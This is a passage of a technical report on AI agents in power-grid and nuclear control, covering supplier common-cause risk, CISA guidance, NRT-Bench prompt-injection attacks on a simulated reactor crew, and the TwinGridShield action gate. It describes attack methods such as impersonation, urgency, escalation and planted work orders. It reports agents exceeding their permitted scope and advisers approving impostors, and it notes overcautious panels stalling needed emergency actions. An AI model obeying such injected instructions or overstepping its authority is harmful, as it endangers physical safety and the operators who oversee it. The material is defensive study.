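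Even a complete record may show only which step went wrong, not why the model wrote it. Investigators could establish, for example, that the planning agent ignored a correct measurement and still not know whether it would do so again. In their guidance for OT, CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be good enough for this kind of equipment.

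### Many utilities, one supplier

The structural category covers failures that spread within one organisation's system of agents. It doesn't cover simultaneous failures at many utilities that buy the same agent, or different agents built on the same language model. These failures can happen even if the utilities' networks aren't connected.

One failure or attack could affect many utilities that use the same supplier's agent. If the supplier's data centre went down, every customer would lose the agent at once. An update could make the model worse at handling one type of substation, and all customers could receive it on the same night. An attacker who finds a document that misleads the agent at one utility could expect it to work at others. An attacker who breaks into the supplier might be able to mislead the agent without such a document.

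Ordinary reliability figures hide this risk. Suppose 20 utilities each have an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five utilities fail on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k \, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about once in 2,000 years. If every failure comes from the shared model instead, all 20 fail together on three or four days a year. Real cases would lie somewhere between. Reliability engineers use a factor $\beta$ for the share of failures with a common cause, which gives a rough chance that all $N$ utilities fail on the same day:

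$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^N .$$

Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause ($\beta = 0.1$), all 20 utilities would fail together about once in 1,000 days. Each utility would measure a 1% failure rate whatever the value of $\beta$, so none could discover the problem by testing its own agent.

If the agents stop working, utilities can postpone maintenance and write urgent switching orders by hand, and customers should keep their power. Wrong orders are more dangerous. Operators prepare for the loss of any single large component and rely on neighbouring operators for help with worse events. Bad switching in several neighbouring areas on the same afternoon could disconnect more lines than operators had planned for and leave them unable to help each other.

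A shared supplier has advantages too. A large company can afford better security staff than a small utility, and when it finds a flaw it can fix it for all its customers at once, so the average failure rate might well fall. But a grid can handle twenty small failures spread over a year much more easily than twenty on the same day, so a lower average doesn't by itself make a shared supplier safer.

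Some of the agencies' general advice would reduce the shared risk. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask vendors which AI models their products contain and where those models run, and to demand notice when a vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice. They also want operators to be able to switch AI features off. The agentic guidance recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked. Utilities could go further by staggering their updates, with a few companies running each new version for some weeks before the others install it.

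Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistake, as they did with the voltage dip in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*.

### Safety functions, drift and fallback

In their OT guidance, CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people and equipment. Their warning against letting language models make safety decisions clearly covers protective relays, so a switching agent should have no access to relay settings. The limit is less obvious in a switching order. The agent can write "test that the line is dead" as a step, but deciding whether the line is dead is a safety decision that a person with a voltage tester has to make. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against independent evidence like the tester's reading.

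The agencies also warn about drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. A language model can drift when a utility builds a substation, renumbers its breakers or connects solar plants that can feed a line from the far end. After such a change, steps that used to make a line safe may leave it live. A vendor can also abruptly make a hosted agent less accurate by replacing the model behind it.

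Logging and repeated testing should reveal drift, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a utility reruns 100 past orders every month and the agent's true error rate has risen from 1% to 3%. The agent still has about a one-in-five chance of making at most one mistake, a result consistent with the old error rate. To notice such a change quickly, the utility needs a much larger set of test orders, including many of the unusual ones where mistakes are most likely.

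Human oversight depends on how many warnings people have to read. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose the agent also screens 1,000 switching orders, of which two are dangerous. If it flags both and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the operator gets 22 warnings, of which only two are real. An operator who has just dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss a real warning too. The agencies' list of risks of AI in OT includes the extra mental load and unnecessary shutdowns that false alarms can cause.

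If performance falls below a limit set in advance, the agencies want the utility to return to conventional automation or manual work. They also want emergency plans to explain how staff can bypass or replace the AI system. This is harder when the agent stops partway through a switching order. Pausing the order usually leaves the equipment as it is, which is safer than guessing the next step, but a line may be out of service while demand rises towards the evening peak. The operator who takes over has to know which steps are complete, and should check with the equipment itself and the field crew because the agent's own record may be what failed.

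### Cloud agents and a grid that has to disconnect

CISA launched an initiative called CI Fortify on 5 May 2026, within days of the agentic guidance. It asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their OT and telephone networks, the internet and suppliers may all be unavailable. In the trade magazine POWER, JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense quotes the initiative's central target as "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". To meet it, a grid operator has to cut the connections between its control systems and the outside world and keep supplying electricity.

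A cloud-hosted agent can't meet that target. The language model runs on the supplier's computers, so the agent stops when the utility cuts the connection, or earlier if an attack takes down the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which CISA and other partners joined in July, includes a plan for an imaginary transmission company that shows when the agent would stop. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access by staff on its own premises, and then cuts every connection between OT and other networks. A cloud agent that reads exported grid data would lose that data by this point. The last two steps cut less important links to other companies' control systems and then isolate the vital systems completely.

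In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate had already asked for three months of isolation and warned that staff would probably have to take over any automated process that crosses the boundary. If the switching agent saves half an hour on each of 40 orders a day, isolation adds 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. The utility would need the extra staff during a crisis, when damage and repairs would probably increase the number of orders. Those staff would also need recent practice at writing orders by hand, which operators may lose if the agent has done it for years.

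A utility could run the model on its own computers inside the OT network. The agent could then keep working through complete isolation, but only if everything it depends on is also inside the network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list shared services that utilities tend to overlook, including login systems, storage, security certificates and clocks. CISA has also flagged licensing servers, according to Castellanos. A local agent with enough computing power could still fail to start because it can't confirm its licence.

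A model run locally may also be less capable. A small local model was enough for the Greek assistant's simple requests but did badly in PowerAgentBench's outage search. A utility might therefore keep a local agent for looking up diagrams and drafting routine orders, and do without the cloud agent's more complex studies during isolation. The local agent would have its own security risks, because isolated systems miss security updates, and staff who bring updates in on memory sticks may also bring in malware.

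A utility could also keep sending data out through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. An outside agent could then continue analysing the grid, but its advice would have to come back by telephone or on paper, and the plan assumes that telephones may not work either. This is still better than letting the agent send commands through a connection that the utility has promised to cut.

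The July guidance recognises that complete physical isolation isn't practical for every operator, especially one with widely scattered sites. In such cases, it recommends strong encryption on shared communication links and practice in rebuilding vital systems. It also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss dependencies. None of this advice mentions AI agents, but a utility could apply it by disconnecting its agent for a week during an isolation exercise and checking whether the switching work still gets done. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also wants operators to discuss communications dependencies and workarounds with their vendors, so a utility could raise its agent's dependencies before it signs a contract.

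### Binding rules

All the guidance described so far is voluntary. When the Australian Signals Directorate's July guidance says operators "must" do something, the word refers to good practice, not a legal duty. But in *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the American advice to become a standard that is hard to ignore after an incident. A utility that lost power because its cloud agent became unavailable would have to explain why it hadn't planned for that.

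The EU AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cyber security. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

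It is unclear whether the Act would treat a switching agent as a safety component. The preamble to the 2024 text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. By that description, an agent that writes routine orders is an operating tool, not a safety component. But the Act's own definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and a wrong switching order can do that. A supplier could also claim the exception for AI that only performs a preparatory task, since the agent drafts orders and a person approves them. That argument is weak if operators usually approve the drafts unchanged, because the agent then strongly influences the decision.

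The Act as passed also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility could install an agent in early 2027 and remain exempt for years. Replacing the agent's language model could alter every order the agent writes, but it isn't clear whether that would count as a significant change.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the binding rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, but they exclude most local distribution networks. The standards sort computer systems by how much harm they could do to the grid, and their strictest duties depend largely on whether a system's failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A switching agent that sends commands through SCADA would very probably meet that test. The utility would then have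 to control access to the agent, install security patches, record its configuration and manage the risks from its supplier.

An agent that only drafts orders on the office network might fall outside most of these duties, because it can affect the equipment only through an operator. Rules on protecting sensitive grid information could still limit what the utility sends to a cloud supplier. Giving the agent one more tool could make the other duties apply too.

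The CIP standards also assume that a person or a conventional program uses each account. For important systems, they require training and background checks for staff with access, and records of the installed software versions. But an agent can't undergo a background check, and the software record may not change when a supplier updates a model that runs elsewhere. Most importantly for validation, no CIP standard requires a utility to measure how often its agent writes a dangerous switching order, or sets a maximum acceptable rate.

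## A simulated nuclear control room run by AI agents under attack

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put a team of AI agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant and sent the agents deceptive messages to measure how often they made dangerous mistakes. They chose a nuclear plant because decades of public documents describe how its crews divide roles, check each other's work and protect a short list of safety functions. In their main comparison, they replayed 149 recorded attacks against four language models. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of the attacks, depending on the model.

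### The crew and its rules

Five agents run the plant. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator controls the primary side, where water carries heat away from the core, and the turbine operator controls the secondary side, where steam drives the turbine. An auxiliary field operator can take only low-impact actions, and a safety technical adviser reviews the others' decisions. All five use the same language model within each run.

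The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as pressures and temperatures, and uses them with the alarms and equipment states to recalculate six critical safety functions at every time step:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- a working heat sink, which carries that heat out of the plant
- an intact reactor cooling circuit
- an intact containment building
- control of radioactivity

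Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the run ends as soon as one is lost.

Fixed rules in ordinary code set the level of authority an action needs, based on the type of action, whether the equipment has a safety role, and whether the plant is in a normal, abnormal or emergency state. A major adjustment to safety equipment needs level 3 authority in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency. The rules forbid some actions outright, including bypassing a safety system, silencing the most important alarms and editing a procedure. The agents don't label their own actions, so an attacker can't lower the required authority by persuading an agent to describe a dangerous action as routine. A grid operator could write similar rules, for example requiring more authority to open a breaker when the network has already lost a line.

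Low-impact actions take effect immediately. Higher-impact actions need approval from a mock human console, a program that follows fixed rules. The console lets researchers see whether the agents ask for approval properly or try to get around it. Unlike a real supervisor, it doesn't get tired and can't call the plant manager to check a claim.

### How outside messages reach the crew

Messages arrive through four channels, each representing a different attacker. An outsider sends regulatory notices, public enquiries or work requests. An impostor claims to be a manager or a maintenance worker. An attacker who has compromised a supplier sends vendor advisories or draft changes to procedures. The fourth attacker controls an auxiliary AI agent that the crew may consult. All four channels are routes for prompt injection, and grid control rooms have similar ones.

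Each attack session lasts at most ten turns. After every message, the attacker gets a short summary that shows whether a safeguard blocked it, which agents reacted, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function has changed. In the original sessions, another language model used these summaries to write its next message. It could build trust before asking for something harmful. It used four broad types of attack: impersonating someone in authority, creating urgency, escalating gradually and trying to extract hidden information. Lee and colleagues report that almost all successful attacks worked within three turns, so a shorter limit would have stopped few of them.

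The attacker can influence the agent that finally acts by deceiving a different agent. For example, a false vendor advisory might convince the reactor operator, who then reports its content to the senior operator as a finding. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured this kind of spread in a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Malicious text passed from one agent to another made the receiving agent exceed its permitted scope in 31% of attempts, and that text never went through the filters on incoming messages. The models dated from 2024, so current rates may differ.

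Paul and Nandy cut the overall success rate of their attacks from 31.2% to 4.2% by combining signed messages, filters between agents, narrow tool permissions and monitoring for unusual traffic. Signatures can stop an outsider from posing as a member of the team. They should help less when an agent accepts a false report, because the agent will sign the message in which it passes the report on.

Manipulation can also weaken as it passes from one agent to the next. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, gave one agent ten social media comments about a political recall vote and passed its judgement down a chain of agents. More than half of the resulting shift in judgement was gone by the third agent, but more of it survived when every agent could read the comments. Forwarding a suspicious message to the whole crew may therefore give it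 more influence, though it also lets more agents question it. The agents in the study almost never repeated the planted claims, so an investigator who reads only the agents' conversation could miss the cause.

### Why the simulator decides what counts as harm

Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the simulator shows that the plant has lost a safety function. Many other safety tests use another language model to judge from the transcript whether an agent did something harmful. In a control room, however, what an agent writes can differ from what happens to the plant. An agent may agree to a dangerous request that the authority rules then block, or refuse one that another agent carries out.

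Errors by a judge model could also hide the differences between the four models. The best and worst models in the NRT-Bench replay differ by only 3.4 percentage points. In *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model disagreed with human reviewers on four of 60 cases, or 6.7%.

The simulator's measure leaves out near misses, such as a function that is degraded but not lost, or a silenced alarm that causes no damage before the session ends. A recorded loss also isn't proof that the attack caused it. Half of the test configurations start with a small coolant leak, which degrades one safety function without any attack. Lee and colleagues attribute each loss to a particular message, but they don't report how often the same crews lose a function without an attack.

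Agents can fail at this kind of work even when no one is attacking them. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shutting down and restarting a simulated reactor, a procedure with 66 actions. A single agent had a completion rate of 66.12%, and a team of three had a rate of 78.46%. These figures are probably the average share of the procedure completed, because a count of successes in 100 trials would give whole percentages. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

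### How often the attacks succeeded

Lee and colleagues first ran live attacks on two models, with new messages written for each. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of 574 sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. They then replayed 149 recorded sessions against these two models and two more, so all four faced identical messages.

| Model | Sessions lost in the replay | Share of 149 | Sessions that only this model lost |
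|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

Lee and colleagues call these frontier models, but all four are relatively small.

Both models did much better in the replay, and Haiku went from doing worse than GPT-5.4 mini to doing slightly better. One likely reason is that a recording can't adapt. If the crew asks a caller to prove who he is, a live attacker can invent an answer, while the recording continues with its next message. Lee and colleagues also left out sessions with ambiguous results when they selected the 149, which may have contributed. They generated some of the recorded attacks against one model, which may bias the set towards that model's weaknesses. The replay is useful for comparing models on the same messages, but it probably understates what a live attacker could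 do.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each session has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, seven sessions give a 52% chance of at least one success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a steeper rise in a public hacking competition. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours after one attempt, and most models did so on nearly all of them after ten.

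### Guardrails and the safety adviser

NRT-Bench has ten optional guardrails, including checks on message signatures, a rule that two agents must agree to high-impact actions, and a requirement to cite a procedure. Lee and colleagues tested the two models with all ten switched on and with all ten off, leaving the authority rules and mock approval in place throughout. They also ran the crew with and without the safety adviser, which could report concerns. The figures below are the shares of live attacks that caused the plant to lose a safety function.

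| Starting state | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, no guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini, all guardrails | Haiku 4.5, no guardrails | Haiku 4.5, all guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Absent | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal | Present | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On average, the guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Haiku. Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model, not the configuration. Their figures don't support that, because the guardrails helped in some configurations and hurt in others for both models. There were also only about 72 sessions for each model in each configuration. Haiku's rise from 33.3% to 43.1% in one configuration amounts to seven more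 successful attacks, which could easily be chance.

With the same guardrails and an adviser, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 1.4% of sessions when attacked from a normal starting state, while Haiku lost one in 43.1%. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap. A vendor that tests guardrails with one model therefore can't promise the same protection with another.

The adviser's effect was just as uneven. With all guardrails on and the plant in a normal state, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Haiku's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Across all four pairs of configurations, though, the adviser lowered each model's rate by an average of about three points. The largest increase came during a coolant leak without guardrails, when adding the adviser raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 23.6% to 40.3%.

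In the logs, the adviser running on Haiku approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-5.4 mini adviser rejected. The adviser always used the same model as the crew, so a message that deceived the crew had a good chance of deceiving the adviser too. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails look for structured requests, while Haiku wrote more of its harmful replies as ordinary prose. This can only partly explain the guardrails' failures, because any action that changes the plant still has to pass the authority rules. Prose could do harm indirectly, by persuading another agent to act or by delaying a necessary response.

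Other experiments also found that the effect of defences written in prose depends on the model. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested an instruction meant to help models resist manipulation through fictional scenarios. The instruction slightly reduced harmful behaviour in all four versions of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but increased it in all four versions of a smaller Llama model.

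Checks on exact tool calls may work more consistently across models. Naik and colleagues tested rule-based checks on six models doing office tasks, and the checks beat a defence written into the prompt by 2.8 to 7.7 points on every model. Most of these researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms they tested. NRT-Bench can't show which of its guardrails depend most on the model, because the experiment always turned all ten on or off together.

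### Choosing a model by its average score

The best and worst models in the replay differ by five lost sessions out of 149, so their order could be due to chance. A utility that picked Haiku for its 8.7% loss rate in the replay would have little reason to expect it to be safer than the others, especially given its 37.5% under live attack.

Lee and colleagues recommend comparing models on the kinds of attack that a particular site is likely to face. Impersonation of authority defeated GPT-5.4 mini in 7 of 31 replayed sessions and Qwen in 2. Urgent requests defeated Qwen more often, in 8 of 48 sessions compared with 4 for GPT-5.4 mini. On these figures, a control room that takes many calls from outside managers might prefer Qwen.

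But these profiles may not be stable. When live attackers posed as the plant manager, they defeated Haiku in 50.0% of sessions and GPT-5.4 mini in 24.2%. In the replay, the same kind of attack defeated Haiku in 5.3% and GPT-5.4 mini in 26.3%. The replay included only 19 such sessions, so a few different outcomes would change the comparison. A utility would need to test each model with messages like those the utility receives, and with attackers who can adapt.

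### Using different models to check each other

Fifty of the 149 attack sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues report that the models' failures hardly overlapped. They calculate that a panel of all four models, acting only when every member agreed, would have stopped all 50 attacks.

Such small overlap is roughly what one would expect if the models failed independently. With failure rates $p_1$ to $p_4$, the chance that one session defeats all four would be

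$$p_1p_2p_3p_4 = 0.114 \times 0.087 \times 0.121 \times 0.114 \approx 0.00014,$$

or 0.02 sessions out of 149. The same assumption gives the other expected values below.

| Number of models defeated | Sessions observed | Sessions expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The observed failures overlap slightly more than independent failures would, though the difference could be due to chance. Independence would still be valuable to a utility, because a model used as a check would then catch most of the other model's mistakes. But zero in 149 is also consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

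The experiment also lacks a simple control because it ran each model on each session only once. If small random differences decide whether an attack works, two runs of the same model would also fail on different sessions. Lee and colleagues would have to repeat the replay with each model to show that a different model is a better check than a second run of the same one.

Evidence from other tasks gives reason to expect more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading every model on a panel could therefore make their errors more alike, even as each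 model became more accurate.

Testing models in pairs may also miss cases where all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. A calculation based on how often each pair failed together had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, but a panel's designers should still count directly how often all its models fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts a software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification also often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read its ambiguities in the same way.

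The evidence is mixed on whether prompt injections that work on one model also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some strategies worked across several model families and on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested, but 95 successful attacks on Qwen worked on none of the closed models. An attacker who knows that a utility uses a panel of models would look for strategies that transfer. The NRT-Bench recordings contain no attacks designed to deceive several models at once.

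A unanimous panel can also block actions that the plant needs. During the coolant leak, the crew is supposed to authorise emergency cooling water, and one deceived or overcautious member could block this. If four models each independently rejected 5% of correct actions, the panel would reject $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$ of them. Cha and colleagues saw a milder version in their three-agent team, whose leader had to approve each plan. The leader caught mistakes before they reached the simulator, but some runs stalled because the planner couldn't produce a plan that the leader would accept. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, which analyses the same reactor scenario, calls this a rejection deadlock. Unanimity is better suited to actions that can wait, such as re-energising a line after maintenance, than to emergencies.

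### From the simulator to a real control room

The simulated plant is a simplified text model whose alarms mostly depend on a single measurement. Lee and colleagues tested only normal operation and the small leak, although the simulator also offers a station blackout and a ruptured steam generator tube. A utility can therefore learn more from the experiment about how agents respond to deception than about how they would affect a real reactor. Even the 1.4% result might not hold with real supervisors, who might scrutinize requests more closely than the mock console does or approve a plausible one without reading it.

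The experiment also has no human crew for comparison, so nobody can say whether a 10% loss rate is better or worse than a trained crew's under the same attacks. People fall for impostors and urgent requests too, but operators can recognise a colleague's voice, call back on a known number or walk down the corridor to ask. Researchers could make the comparison by giving licensed operators the 149 recorded sessions in a training simulator.

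## Checking an agent's action against a model of the grid

The authority rules in NRT-Bench and the Greek assistant's control layer decide whether an agent may take a certain kind of action, but they don't calculate how that action would change the flows on a grid. An action gate can do this by simulating each command on a network twin and releasing it only if the result stays within limits. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can only send proposals to the gate. The gate rejects a command that would overload a line, whether the agent misread a measurement, followed a planted instruction or obeyed a genuine request from its operator.

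### A well-formed command that overloads a line

Consider a grid with three buses, where a power plant at bus 1 sends 285 MW to a city at bus 3. One line runs directly between them, and a second route goes through bus 2. All three lines have the same reactance $x$, which measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current. In a simplified calculation called DC power flow, the flow on a line equals the difference between the voltage angles $\theta$ at its ends, divided by its reactance. Both routes have the same end points, but the one through bus 2 has twice the reactance:

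$$F_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_3}{x}, \qquad F_{\text{via 2}} = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_3}{2x}.$$

The direct line therefore carries twice as much power as the other route, 190 MW compared with 95 MW. Both flows are within the routes' ratings of 250 MW and 150 MW.

Suppose someone has altered a work order to instruct the agent to open the direct line to clear a diagnostic code, an attack Rafy gives as an example. The command passes a format check because the line exists and the operation is permitted. But with the direct line open, the route through bus 2 would have to carry all 285 MW, or 190% of its rating. Relays would probably disconnect that route too, and the city would lose its supply from the plant. The gate calculates this flow before any breaker moves and blocks the command.

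### The release rule

TwinGridShield accepts four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off part of the load at a bus, or do nothing. It checks the format of each command and then applies the command to a read-only copy of the current grid state. If $x$ now stands for that state, $a$ for the proposed action and $\hat f(x,a)$ for the state that the network twin predicts, the release rule is

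$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[\text{format of } a \text{ is valid}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x,a) \in \mathcal{S}].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the gate releases a command only if both are true. The modelled safe set $\mathcal{S}$ is

$$\mathcal{S} = \{x : C(x)=1,\ |F_\ell(x)| \le F_\ell^{\max},\ P_i^{\min} \le P_i \le P_i^{\max},\ L(x) \le L^{\max}\}.$$

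$C(x)=1$ means the network is still connected and the power flow has a solution. The other conditions limit the flow $F_\ell$ on every line to its rating, the output $P_i$ of every generator to its range, and the load the utility has cut off, $L(x)$, to a budget, with a separate budget for critical customers.

If a command fails the check, the gate blocks it, lists the limits it would have violated, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The gate also records every decision in a log. Each entry depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry makes it inconsistent with those that follow.

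Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of the safe set, on three assumptions:

- Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
- The equipment carries out only commands that the gate has released.
- The network twin exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set uses.

Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds because every released command has a predicted result inside $\mathcal{S}$, and if the prediction is exact, the real result is inside $\mathcal{S}$ too. Engineers can satisfy the assumptions about the command path by giving the agent no other route to the equipment, and they can test this with ordinary methods. No network twin predicts a real grid exactly, so the value of the guarantee depends on the size of the twin's errors.

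### The 14-bus experiment

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 5 generators and a total of 20 lines and transformers. The standard data includes no useful line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating to 135% of its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. Rafy ran 500 trials under attack and 500 without, varying the load slightly each time.

A random generator, not a language model, proposed the actions. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action with 84% probability under attack, and it produced 421 unsafe proposals in the 500 attacked trials. A format check allowed all 421, a text filter allowed 210, and TwinGridShield allowed none. These results don't measure how often a real agent would follow a planted instruction.

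The text filter stopped about half of the attacks, which also follows from the design, since two of Rafy's four styles of injected text contained phrases that the filter looked for. A better filter might stop more, but it would still check the wording rather than the action's effect on the grid. TwinGridShield also blocked 40 unsafe proposals in the trials without an attack, where there was no malicious text for a filter to find.

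TwinGridShield's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same DC model determined both which actions were unsafe and which ones the gate should block. If the model had the wrong reactance for a line, the error would have affected both equally, and the gate would still have scored perfectly. The result confirms only that the program follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges, and more trials of the same kind would not change that.

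### Errors in the gate's own model

In the three-bus grid, suppose the agent proposes raising the plant's output by 60 MW to replace an expensive generator in the city. The transfer would rise from 285 to 345 MW. Flow on the direct line would rise from 190 to 230 MW, and the other 115 MW would take the route through bus 2. The gate releases the command because 230 MW is below the model's rating of 250 MW for the direct line. But if the line's true rating is 20% lower, at 200 MW, the command takes the line from a safe load to a 15% overload.

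An error like this is quite possible on a hot afternoon, when a network twin that still used cool-weather ratings would overestimate the capacity of many lines at once.

Rafy measured the effect of such errors in a separate set of 1,000 proposals by leaving the gate's model unchanged but judging safety with different loads or lower ratings. The table gives the unsafe-approval rate, the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate released.

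| Size of error | Random errors in measured load at each bus | All true ratings below modelled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors did more damage than random load errors because they were all in the same direction. Random load errors partly cancel out, since a line's flow depends on the load at many buses. An attacker who falsified measurements would choose errors that don't cancel. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that neither TwinGridShield nor related studies corrupted the data that the agent and its gate share.

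The rate could be even higher than 30.09%. Rafy left out trials in which the grid was already unsafe before the action, which removed 159 of the 1,000 trials at the largest rating error. The rate also depends on which actions reach the gate. In the main experiment, the generator picked its unsafe actions from the eight most severe ones available, and the gate rejects an action that far exceeds a limit even if the rating is somewhat wrong. If more proposals were close to the limits, the gate would release a larger share of the unsafe ones.

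A safety margin helps with errors of a known size. If the gate treated every rating as 20% lower than in its model, it would block the 345 MW transfer. But on a cool day, when the direct line can carry 250 MW, the margin would limit the transfer to 300 MW instead of 375 MW. The utility would lose a fifth of that transfer capacity and have to run the expensive generator more often.

The gate's calculation method adds another error, which Rafy's mismatch tests don't measure. DC power flow assumes that every bus is at its rated voltage and that lines lose no power. *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) compared it with the full calculation, AC power flow, as a way to detect malicious SCADA commands. On a 30-bus network, the DC version failed to predict some overloads that the AC version found, with a false-negative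 rate of about 20%. A shortened AC calculation, which started from the grid's last known state and stopped after fewer rounds, had an average rate of 0.01%.

The shortened calculation took about 200 milliseconds on a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 buses. An agent usually takes seconds to produce a command, so a utility has little reason to accept DC errors for speed. But Lin and colleagues treated AC power flow as correct and used the same line ratings throughout, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't have corrected the wrong rating in the three-bus example.

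### Interlocks, monitors and shields

Engineers have long used simple gates on dangerous equipment, such as the substation interlock that stops a disconnector from opening while the breaker beside it is closed. The interlock relies on fixed logic and the positions of a few nearby devices, which makes it easy to test. It can't detect that opening a line in one substation will overload another line 50 kilometres away, because the overload depends on power flows across the whole network.

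Computer scientists developed a more general version called runtime enforcement, in which a monitor watches a program and stops any step that would break a security policy. Lin and colleagues applied a similar idea to power grids with a system that reads SCADA commands on the network, calculates what each would do, and recloses a breaker if the command to open it was malicious. TwinGridShield calculates a command's effects before the command goes out, so it doesn't have to reverse any damage.

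Control engineers use a related design for aircraft and other machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a complex, unverified controller and switches to a verified backup when a safety limit is close. One system keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over with a preset roll and pull-up. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule that closely resembles Rafy's: predict the next state, pass the command on if that state is safe, and otherwise use the backup.

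TwinGridShield's fallback is to do nothing and call a person. This is usually reasonable on a grid, because refusing to open a line leaves it in service. Another option is to reduce the command. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) describes an agent for a local energy market with a gate that scales back the power fed into the grid until every voltage and line flow is within limits. In the three-bus grid, such a gate could reduce a request for 435 MW to the 375 MW that the direct line can carry. This wouldn't work for a command to open a breaker, because a breaker is either open or closed.

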